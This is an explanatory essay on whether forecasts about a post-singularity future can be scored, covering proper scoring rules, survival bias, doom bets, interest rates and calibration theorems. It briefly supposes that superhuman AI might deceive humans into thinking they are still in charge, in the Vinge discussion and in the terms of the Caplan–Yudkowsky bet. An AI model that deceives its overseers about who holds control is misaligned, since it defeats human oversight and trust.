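# Whether forecasts can be evaluated for futures beyond human comprehension

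## The claim that the future becomes unforeseeable, and what evaluating a forecast means

Forecast evaluation is the practice of judging how good statements about the future are. Meteorologists and psychologists mostly do this by collecting forecasts that carry a probability and comparing the probabilities with what happened. This works only if people can describe the event in advance and somebody is around afterwards to check whether it occurred. Both conditions are in doubt if, as some claim, the world is heading for a technological singularity, a supposed point after which change driven by greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier models of the future unusable. It is unclear what would make one forecast about the time after such a point better than another.

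### From Good to Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, and in the same passage (reproduced on the website organism.earth) he predicted that this would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

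Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. He made no such forecast about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, asking only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, developed that remark into a thesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, he argued, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that run these experiments faster still would put the world into a new regime, a set of conditions in which "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought this regime would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.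 He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

Still, the essay makes many forecasts. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "within thirty years" for thirty years. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs on the way. He also wrote that if the singularity was never going to happen, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. Anyone can check these forecasts because they all concern events up to the singularity.

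Vinge later made a milder claim in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He then ranked several versions of the event by likelihood, while joking that he had no business speculating. Robin Hanson, who had tried to pin the concept down, gave up and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. "Less understandable" could mean almost anything, so the complaint fits the 1998 wording better than it fits Vinge's definite and very strong claim in 1993 that "our models must be discarded".

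Whether any of this will happen is a separate dispute. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth.

### Which singularity is unforeseeable?

People use the word "singularity" for several claims, most of which do not imply that the future is unforeseeable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

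The Accelerating Change school holds that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict "with fair precision" when new technologies will arrive. This is close to the opposite of Vinge's claim that the future becomes unforeseeable.

Good belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core idea is his loop, in which smarter minds build smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence reaches physical limits. The thesis is about how fast and how far intelligence grows, so someone could accept all of it and still think that parts of the outcome are predictable.

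Only the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, denies that the future can be foreseen. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will create a different kind of future, far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman intelligence is created is "absolutely unpredictable", because you must be at least as smart as that intelligence to know what it would do, just as you must play chess at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012) compares the situation to a black hole, whose edge no observer can see past.

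Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people combine the schools even though their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 has rejected the strong Event Horizon claim. If that claim is true, no forecast about what comes after such AI deserves trust. If only the core claim is true, the future will be very strange, but some forecasts about it may still be better than others. Vinge's 1998 wording is closer to the core claim.

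### What "beyond comprehension" can mean

At least three different situations go by this name, and a forecast breaks at a different place in each.

The forecaster may be unable to work out what will happen. A club player watching Deep Blue knows every legal move and will see the chosen one within minutes, but cannot say beforehand which it will be. The question and the eventual answer are both clear, and the forecast is weak only because the player's probabilities are poor.

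The forecaster may lack the concepts to describe what will happen. Vinge expected minds whose pieces others can copy and merge, and which grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. In such a world "How many people will be alive in 2150?" may have no answer even for somebody who knows all the facts. He thought that the ordinary frame of good and evil would fail too, since it presupposes separate, unchanging minds. Here the trouble begins with the question. (An extreme case is unawareness, in which a person lacks the very idea of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.)

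There may also be nobody left, or nobody able, to check a forecast. If a forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 10% probability and it happens, no human will be left to score the forecast. Survivors could also be misled. One of Vinge's hopes for people who stay unaltered is that the superhuman minds might give them the appearance of being the masters. If someone in 1993 had forecast that humans would still be in charge in 2100, people in that situation might wrongly mark the forecast correct because they seemed to be in charge.

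These conditions can occur separately. Extinction by an asteroid is easy to describe, and astronomers may have a decent idea of its probability, but nobody could confirm it afterwards. A chess engine's next move is hard to predict but trivial to confirm. An argument for one kind of incomprehensibility therefore does not establish the others.

### The parts of an evaluated forecast

Evaluating a forecast starts with a question that names an event, a date and the criteria for deciding whether the event happened. Good supplied a definition and a deadline, but his definition would have been hard for a judge to apply. "All the intellectual activities" of any human covers many abilities, and a machine might far surpass everyone at mathematics but not at telling jokes.

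To be evaluated, a forecast also has to state its probability as a number. "More probable than not" covers everything above 50%, including both 51% and 99%. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a psychologist's study of how to measure forecasting performance, treats probabilistic forecasts as statements of how certain the forecaster is that an event will occur. On this reading, a person can give a probability to something that has never happened before. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a personal belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because if he had set it at exactly zero, no evidence, not even God's appearance, could have changed his mind.

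Settling a question means determining, by the stated criteria, whether the event happened. Good's deadline passed at the end of 2000, and the event had not happened.

A score then turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Good had said 60%, his score would have been 0.36. That score alone would be little evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because events that deserve a probability of 60% fail to happen four times in ten. The last part is therefore the track record, a forecaster's scores over many settled questions.

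A forecaster can score better than another just by having easier cases. Yates gave the example of two diagnosticians who estimate each patient's probability of having a certain disease. Diagnostician A's average score is 0.13 and Diagnostician B's is 0.23, where lower is better. The base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened, was 10% among A's patients and 45% among B's. Someone who gave every patient the base rate for their group would have scored 0.09 on A's patients (0.10 × 0.90) and about 0.25 on B's (0.45 × 0.55), so A did worse than the base rate and B did slightly better.

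Knowing a base rate is a kind of expertise. Yates remarked that a banker who makes personal loans knows how often people default on them, while the average layperson has no idea. The banker also has an obvious reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. No reference class is obvious for greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge's analogy was the rise of humankind, which makes a class with one member. A sceptic could choose past promises by AI enthusiasts and get a very different base rate, and it is hard to see what fact would show that either class is wrong.

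A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and settling it. One record Yates examined belonged to a Chicago weather forecaster who gave the chance of rain 12 hours ahead. Good's horizon was about 35 years, some 25,000 times as long. The weather forecaster can build a respectable record in one season. Someone who made forecasts like Good's, and waited for each to settle before making the next, would complete one or two in a career.

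### What "evaluating" can mean

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, wrote that a forecast can be good in three ways. It can match what the forecaster really thinks, match what happens, and benefit the people who use it to make decisions. For claims about a transformed world, a more useful division is between what people can evaluate before the outcome and what they can evaluate only after it.

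Evaluating a forecast ordinarily means comparing it with the outcome. *Forecast verification* likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until the result is known. The guide calls for both accuracy and skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as the long-run average. This is the strictest sense of evaluation, and it requires every part of the forecast to work, including someone to determine the outcome.

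Before the outcome is known, people often trust a forecaster's new probability because the earlier ones did well. This is reasonable to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling many results makes the statistics steadier but can hide variations in performance and bias the result towards the regime that supplied most of the cases, such as days without severe weather. A forecaster could have an excellent record on calm days and be useless at predicting storms. The same problem applies to forecasts about a singularity, because every settled forecast comes from before the event.

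A coherence check tests whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability, so it requires no outcomes. A forecaster who gives 30% to a superhuman machine by 2030 and 20% to one by 2040 has made a mistake, since anything that exists by 2030 has arrived by 2040. People who act on incoherent probabilities expose themselves to series of bets that they lose whatever happens, though Yates added that nobody knew how much harm this does in practice. A coherence check can expose bad forecasts but can't identify good ones, because, as Yates also pointed out, a set of forecasts can be perfectly coherent and still be "completely worthless" as a guide to events.

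Coherence is different from what Murphy called consistency, which is the match between the published forecast and the forecaster's private judgment. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and publishes 50% to be safe is inconsistent but may still be coherent. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had no access to the private judgments of the weather forecasters they studied, and observed that outsiders can seldom verify consistency.

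People can also judge a forecast by its usefulness for decisions, which may be lower or higher than its accuracy suggests. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps nobody. A model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, but it may be very valuable to the forecaster who has to write the public warning. Murphy defined usefulness as the benefits that decision makers actually realize, so measuring it also requires waiting for the outcome. Part of the judgment can be made earlier, however. An airport manager who knows that unexpected fog costs far more than a false alarm can decide, before any fog appears, to prefer a forecast that errs towards predicting fog.

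## How forecasts are scored, and what scoring requires

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. Higher log scores are better, up to a maximum of zero, whereas lower Brier scores are better.

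| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports how well language models forecast about 1,500 questions, mostly on politics, business and the courts, that were settled in late 2025. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179.

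The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%, where many forecasts of catastrophes fall. Suppose the right probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, this mistake adds 0.000081 to the Brier penalty, the same amount as saying 50.9% when the right answer is 50%. Under the log score, the first mistake's average penalty is almost 90 times the second's. The log score is therefore probably the better choice for rare disasters, although a forecaster who says 0% even once and turns out to be wrong has an average score of minus infinity forever.

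### Why the scores reward honesty

Both are proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters the best expected score for stating the probability they believe. For the log score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports q. The expected score is

S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q < p, zero when q = p, and negative when q > p, so reporting q = p gives the highest expected score. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p.

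Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between probability and outcome, without the squaring, someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they could expect a lower penalty by exaggerating.

The proof multiplies one score by p, multiplies another by 1 − p, and adds the results. This relies on three assumptions, all of which are safe when forecasting tomorrow's rain. The event must be defined well enough that it either happens or doesn't. Someone must be there to determine the outcome and assign the score in either case. And a point must be worth the same to the forecaster in both cases, which requires at least that the forecaster is alive in both.

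### Questions that lose their meaning

Question writers check the definition with the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Even wording that looks careful may fail. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. To count, a country had to declare officially that it possessed nuclear weapons and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that a clairvoyant might still have had to ask what a "formally declared nuclear power" was, and they checked how far the accuracy results changed when they recoded disputed outcomes.

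Questions can also fail because the source of the answer disappears. Bosse and colleagues report that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul roughly 8% of its questions. An expert who checked 100 of their own questions by hand found three to annul, all because data was missing. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the sources named in the question never published the figure. These questions had horizons of about three months or less.

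Over longer horizons, the terms used in a forecast may no longer have one clear meaning. GDP growth is an example. An economy might produce 50 units of food and 50 units of computing, each at $1 a unit, and twenty years later produce 100 units of food, still at $1, and 50,000 units of computing at a tenth of a cent. At the old prices, output has grown 501-fold, or about 36% a year. At the new prices, it has grown threefold, or less than 6% a year. A forecast that growth will average more than 30% a year is therefore right or wrong depending on which prices the statistician uses. Statistical offices reduce the problem by updating their prices regularly, and a forecasting question could specify the method. The clairvoyant could then answer the question, but the answer might have little to do with what the forecaster meant by growth.

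Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes an attempt to fix this. The economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a 20-year bet on world economic growth. Caplan promised to "strive to count 'weird' production", such as whatever autonomous AIs might build in outer space, even if official statistics leave it out because no human makes or buys it. This makes the bet more relevant but harder to settle, because nobody has said how to price things that no one sells, such as a space station built by AIs.

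Employment has a similar weakness as a measure. Official surveys generally count people as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week. If AI systems did nearly everything and every adult was paid to spend an hour a week approving their decisions, the statistics would show full employment.

Even the word "human" needs a definition. In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if "biological humans" are still running around on the surface of the Earth, even if an AI is deceiving them about their situation. This definition makes the bet easy to settle. It also means that Caplan wins if an AI keeps a few thousand people alive and takes everything else in the universe. Yudkowsky wrote into the same terms that he actually cares about humanity's share of the cosmos,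 but he accepted a question he thought less important because a judge could answer it.

### When one answer is less likely to count

Suppose that somebody scores a "yes" with probability a and a "no" with probability b, and that the forecaster gets some fixed amount, such as nothing, when nobody scores the question. The part of the expected log score that depends on the report is then

pa ln q + (1 − p)b ln(1 − q).

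This is the earlier expression with pa in place of p and (1 − p)b in place of 1 − p, so the same calculation gives the best report as

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The Brier score leads to the same formula. Forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs only when a and b differ. If the two are equal, they cancel, and honesty is still best however few questions get a score.

If 1,000 questions are about disasters that each have a 10% chance of happening, we should expect 100 disasters and 900 non-events. If a disaster usually wipes out the records, so that a = 0.2 and b = 1, only 20 of the disasters enter the record, along with all 900 non-events. The forecast that scores best on this record is 20/920, or about 2.2%. An honest forecaster who said 10% every time would have an average Brier score of 0.027, worse than the 0.021 for one who said 2.2%, and would appear to overestimate the risk.

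The 2.2% is the probability of a disaster given that somebody scores the question, and anyone who knows a and b can work back from it to the 10%. This is impossible for human extinction, where a = 0. The best report is then zero whether the forecaster thinks the probability of extinction is 1% or 90%, and no correction can recover the belief. Many people would report honestly anyway, out of principle or for the sake of their reputation, but scoring gives them no incentive to, and forecasters who reported zero will have the best scores in every record that survives.

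The bias can also run the other way. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked for probabilities of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years. The 100-year question can't settle as "no" until 2097, but a war would settle it as "yes" at once if somebody survived to record it. Scoring only the settled questions before 2097 would therefore make b = 0, and forecasters would get their best expected score by reporting 100%. The usual remedy is to wait for the deadline before scoring either answer, or to split the century into shorter periods and score each when it ends.

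### Bets on the end of the world

Even if somebody is sure to settle the question, the forecaster may value the reward more in one world than in the other. The same formula covers this if a and b stand for how much the forecaster values the reward in each. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that AI will make everybody enormously rich by 2040, and that a cash prize would matter a tenth as much to them if it did. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, their best report is about 9%.

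A bet can get around this by paying the pessimist first, so that they can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human ones) has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

If d is the probability of doom, Yudkowsky repays with probability 1 − d, thirteen years after he gets the money. At a real discount rate of 2% a year, $200 in 2030 is worth 200/1.02¹³, or about $155, in 2017. He therefore breaks even when 100 = (1 − d) × 155, which makes d about 35%. This break-even probability depends heavily on the discount rate. It is 50% with no discounting and about zero at 5.5%, because money doubles in 13 years at that rate. Caplan noticed this and wrote that he saw the bet as primarily about whether real interest rates would stay below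 5.5%.

We can safely conclude that Caplan put the probability of doom below 35%, since he calls the worry fanciful, but not that Yudkowsky put it above 35%. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two multi-thousand-dollar bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to exploit this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

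The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same thread how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 2%, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would not have had to repay the bank if the world ended either. For anyone who can borrow on such terms, the bet is a bad deal at every value of d. Other readers pointed out that Yudkowsky might default or that both men might forget the bet. If Caplan thought there was a one-in-ten chance that he wouldn't be paid even if the world survived, his break-even probability would fall from 35% to 28%.

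*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan has since repeated the bet, paying Greg Colburn $250 against $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to go, discounting at 2% hardly matters, and the break-even probability is about 46%. Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to somebody nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has much less force against somebody who gave it 10% in 2017. Spread over 13 years, 10% is a risk of about 0.8% a year, which would justify saving only slightly less.

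### What interest rates should reveal

If a bet on doom is effectively a loan, the loan market may already contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that it does in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. This makes savings scarce and lets lenders charge more, so real interest rates should rise today. Anyone can look up these rates beforehand, so using them as evidence doesn't require anyone to survive the event or agree on what happened.

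The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for its own sake, including the risk of extinction. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI "transformative", gives 31%. The same arithmetic applies to the 2017 bet. A 35% chance of doom over 13 years is about 3.3% a year, and adding this to a 2% rate gives roughly 5.5%, the rate at which Caplan would have done as well by lending.

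The evidence on growth comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly, and from professional economists' long-run forecasts for 89 countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point. But expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, and often only 1% to 3%. The evidence on mortality comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the direction of the effect for modest changes, but it is a guess whether the real rate would still rise by about half as much as growth if growth went from 2% to 30%.

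In March 2026, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He reads this as a sign that markets see little chance of 30% growth any time soon. He doesn't think we could tell from interest rates whether growth is about to reach 5%. An earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allowed that rates could instead be low because markets are badly wrong about AI.

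Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that, within 30 years, humanity dies out or becomes so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. That lowers the value of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points. If the rate would have been 2% without AI (nobody knows the true figure), a rate of 2.75% is compatible with a probability of about 20%. So the argument is strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of a transformation, but only weak evidence against their considering it a serious possibility.

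Rates might also not rise at all, for several reasons that Chow and colleagues discuss. Uncertainty encourages people to save as a precaution. With σ = 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth has no effect on the rate if the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2 points to about 14. If AI brings wonderful new things to buy, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich people become. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everybody equally gives them no reason to save less. These last two exceptions apply only to growth, so the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This matters because g could be 6% or 36% in the same economy, as the example of food and computing shows.

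In the most direct test so far, bond yields moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The fall was statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not in a window of 30 on either side (p = 0.13).

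They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each date. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner. Taken at face value in a standard model, these falls imply that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make investors expect less of both. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, so the kind of release seems to matter too.

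Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked a related question about the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and expectations of AI-driven growth are a popular explanation. They added up the changes in four daily estimates over three-day windows around AI releases and found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. Their approach to AI news comes from Andrews and Farboodi, so the result is not fully independent confirmation. Three-day windows would also miss gradual changes in investors' expectations.

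Andrews and Farboodi list several ways good news about AI could lower yields. The gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Caleb Maresca works out another case in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, where households differ in what they own, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), instead found that interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. It assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth at the time of arrival.

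## What a record of good calibration proves

People deciding whether to trust a forecaster usually look at the track record, hoping most of all to find calibration, or agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough reason to take the same forecaster seriously when they give a 10% chance to something unprecedented, because it is only one part of accuracy and people can achieve it without knowing anything about the subject.

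### Calibration and discrimination

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination.

To calculate them, sort the N forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group k contains n_k forecasts, each of which stated the probability f_k, and a fraction o_k of its events happened. Across all N forecasts, the fraction of events that happened is the base rate, ō. Then

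calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)²,

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō),

discrimination = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)².

Calibration error is zero if, in every group, events happened exactly as often as the forecaster said. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is the score someone would get by always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination, which statisticians call "resolution", is high if events happened much more often in some groups than in others. Higher discrimination lowers the score, and lower scores are better.

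Suppose it rains on four days out of ten. Ruth forecasts a 40% chance of rain every day. Sam says 90% on five days, four of which are wet, and 10% on the other five, which are all dry. Tess has the same information as Sam but interprets it backwards, so she says 10% when he says 90% and 90% when he says 10%.

| | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
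| Ruth | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sam | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Tess | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her perfect calibration is also partly luck. Even if 40% were the right probability every day, there would be exactly four wet days in ten only about a quarter of the time. Sam's calibration is slightly off, but his Brier score is much better. Tess has the worst score, yet her forecasts contain as much information as Sam's. Someone who noticed the pattern could read her 10% as 80% and her 90% as 0%, and would then score 0.08, which is better than Sam's score.

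Nobody can do the same for Ruth, because nothing in her forecasts separates wet days from dry ones. The weather forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but can't improve discrimination. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that people can even make the correction as the forecasts come in. Each time a forecaster says 70%, their method substitutes the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the same forecaster said 70%. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error, whatever the weather. They conclude that experts should be tested on their Brier scores, not on calibration alone.

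Economic forecasts can stay calibrated even as they become less informative. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, examined average forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. Yet the forecasts were far less accurate one quarter ahead than for the current quarter, entirely because of a loss of discrimination. In the Bank of England's forecasts, discrimination fell gradually towards zero at longer horizons, after which calibration often got worse too. A forecaster of the distant future could likewise stay calibrated for a while by using base rates, without knowing which possible future is more likely than usual. If the regime changes, those base rates may be wrong.

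### What forecasters must expect of themselves

The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that anyone whose probabilities are coherent must expect to be calibrated. His forecaster predicts one event a day, such as rain, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone else selects a set of days, using any rule that relies only on information available beforehand, such as "all days on which the forecast was about 30%". By the theorem, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on the selected days will converge on the average forecast for those days as their number grows.

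Each day's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Someone who forecasts 30% believes the error will be +0.7 with probability 30% and −0.3 with probability 70%, which averages to zero. Their expected error is zero every day, whatever they forecast and whatever happened before, so they can't expect the errors to accumulate in one direction. According to their own probabilities, the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or at most half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

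Dawid found this disturbing. If a forecaster names, each day, a temperature that tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days for years, a sensible person would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But each forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster has seen, including the earlier failures, so the forecaster must still think that tomorrow's chance is 50%. Strictly speaking, anybody who corrects their numbers in light of the record is incoherent. Dawid thought that people should correct them anyway, and should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program. The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the principle Good applied to God, that nothing possible should get a probability of exactly zero. A coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to miscalibration, which is obviously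 possible.

The theorem gives little reason to trust forecasts in a new regime, since it describes what forecasters must believe about themselves, not whether they are right. Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper when it appeared, noted that to have the beliefs the theorem requires, a person would need to anticipate every future discovery that might bear on the weather, when it would be published, and how it would change each forecast. Kadane considered this humanly impossible even for forecasting rain. It is harder still for someone who lacks the concepts to describe what they are forecasting.

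Daily feedback matters too. Suppose somebody gives a 30% chance to each of 100 dramatic events by 2050, because they see a 30% chance of a singularity that would bring about all of them and expect none of them otherwise. The forecaster is coherent, and 30% may be the right probability, but either all 100 events happen or none does, so the observed frequency will be 0% or 100% and the calibration error will be 0.09 or 0.49. For the same reason, if none of the events happens, somebody who gave each of them 1% will appear to have been right 100 times, although they were right only once.

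### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid wondered whether any coherent forecasting method could stay calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any method, he described a world in which the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, when the forecaster says 20%, the probability is 70%, so it rains on 70% of the days with a 20% forecast.

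So no such method is guaranteed to stay calibrated in the next regime, though some may. Oakes's world is designed to make one particular method fail, and real weather doesn't react to forecasts. People do, so such a world is less far-fetched for forecasts about societies than for forecasts about rain.

Foster and Vohra (1998) found in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. This holds even if an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method and the whole history, as long as the opponent can't foresee today's random draw.

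Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who tries to keep the calibration error low, and an opponent, who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy in advance could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point, and end up with very little calibration error. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single randomised strategy that does about as well against all the opponent's strategies. Using it requires no knowledge of the weather, but it does require many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that in general the error can't shrink faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so reducing it tenfold takes at least a hundred times as many.

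Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simpler example. Alice tests whether Bob is an expert by checking only whether his average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Bob starts by saying 50%. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far have averaged less than the frequency of rain, and 0% whenever they have averaged more. After n days, his average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by exactly 0.5/n, or half a percentage point after 100 days, whatever the weather. Bob passes even in the worst case, where every forecast after the first is completely wrong and has a Brier score of 1.

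Alice could choose a better test, but Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that this wouldn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to any test that meets two conditions. It must be unlikely to fail a real expert, someone who knows the true probabilities, and it must use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob has actually made. If Bob knows the test and a real expert would pass it 95% of the time, he can find a randomised strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Collecting more data doesn't help Alice. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved a similar result for tests that use an infinitely long record.

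Most forecasters with good records are probably just reporting what they think, and none of this shows that they are bluffing. But the theorems show that passing a test of this kind doesn't by itself prove knowledge, and they suggest what else Alice could ask for.

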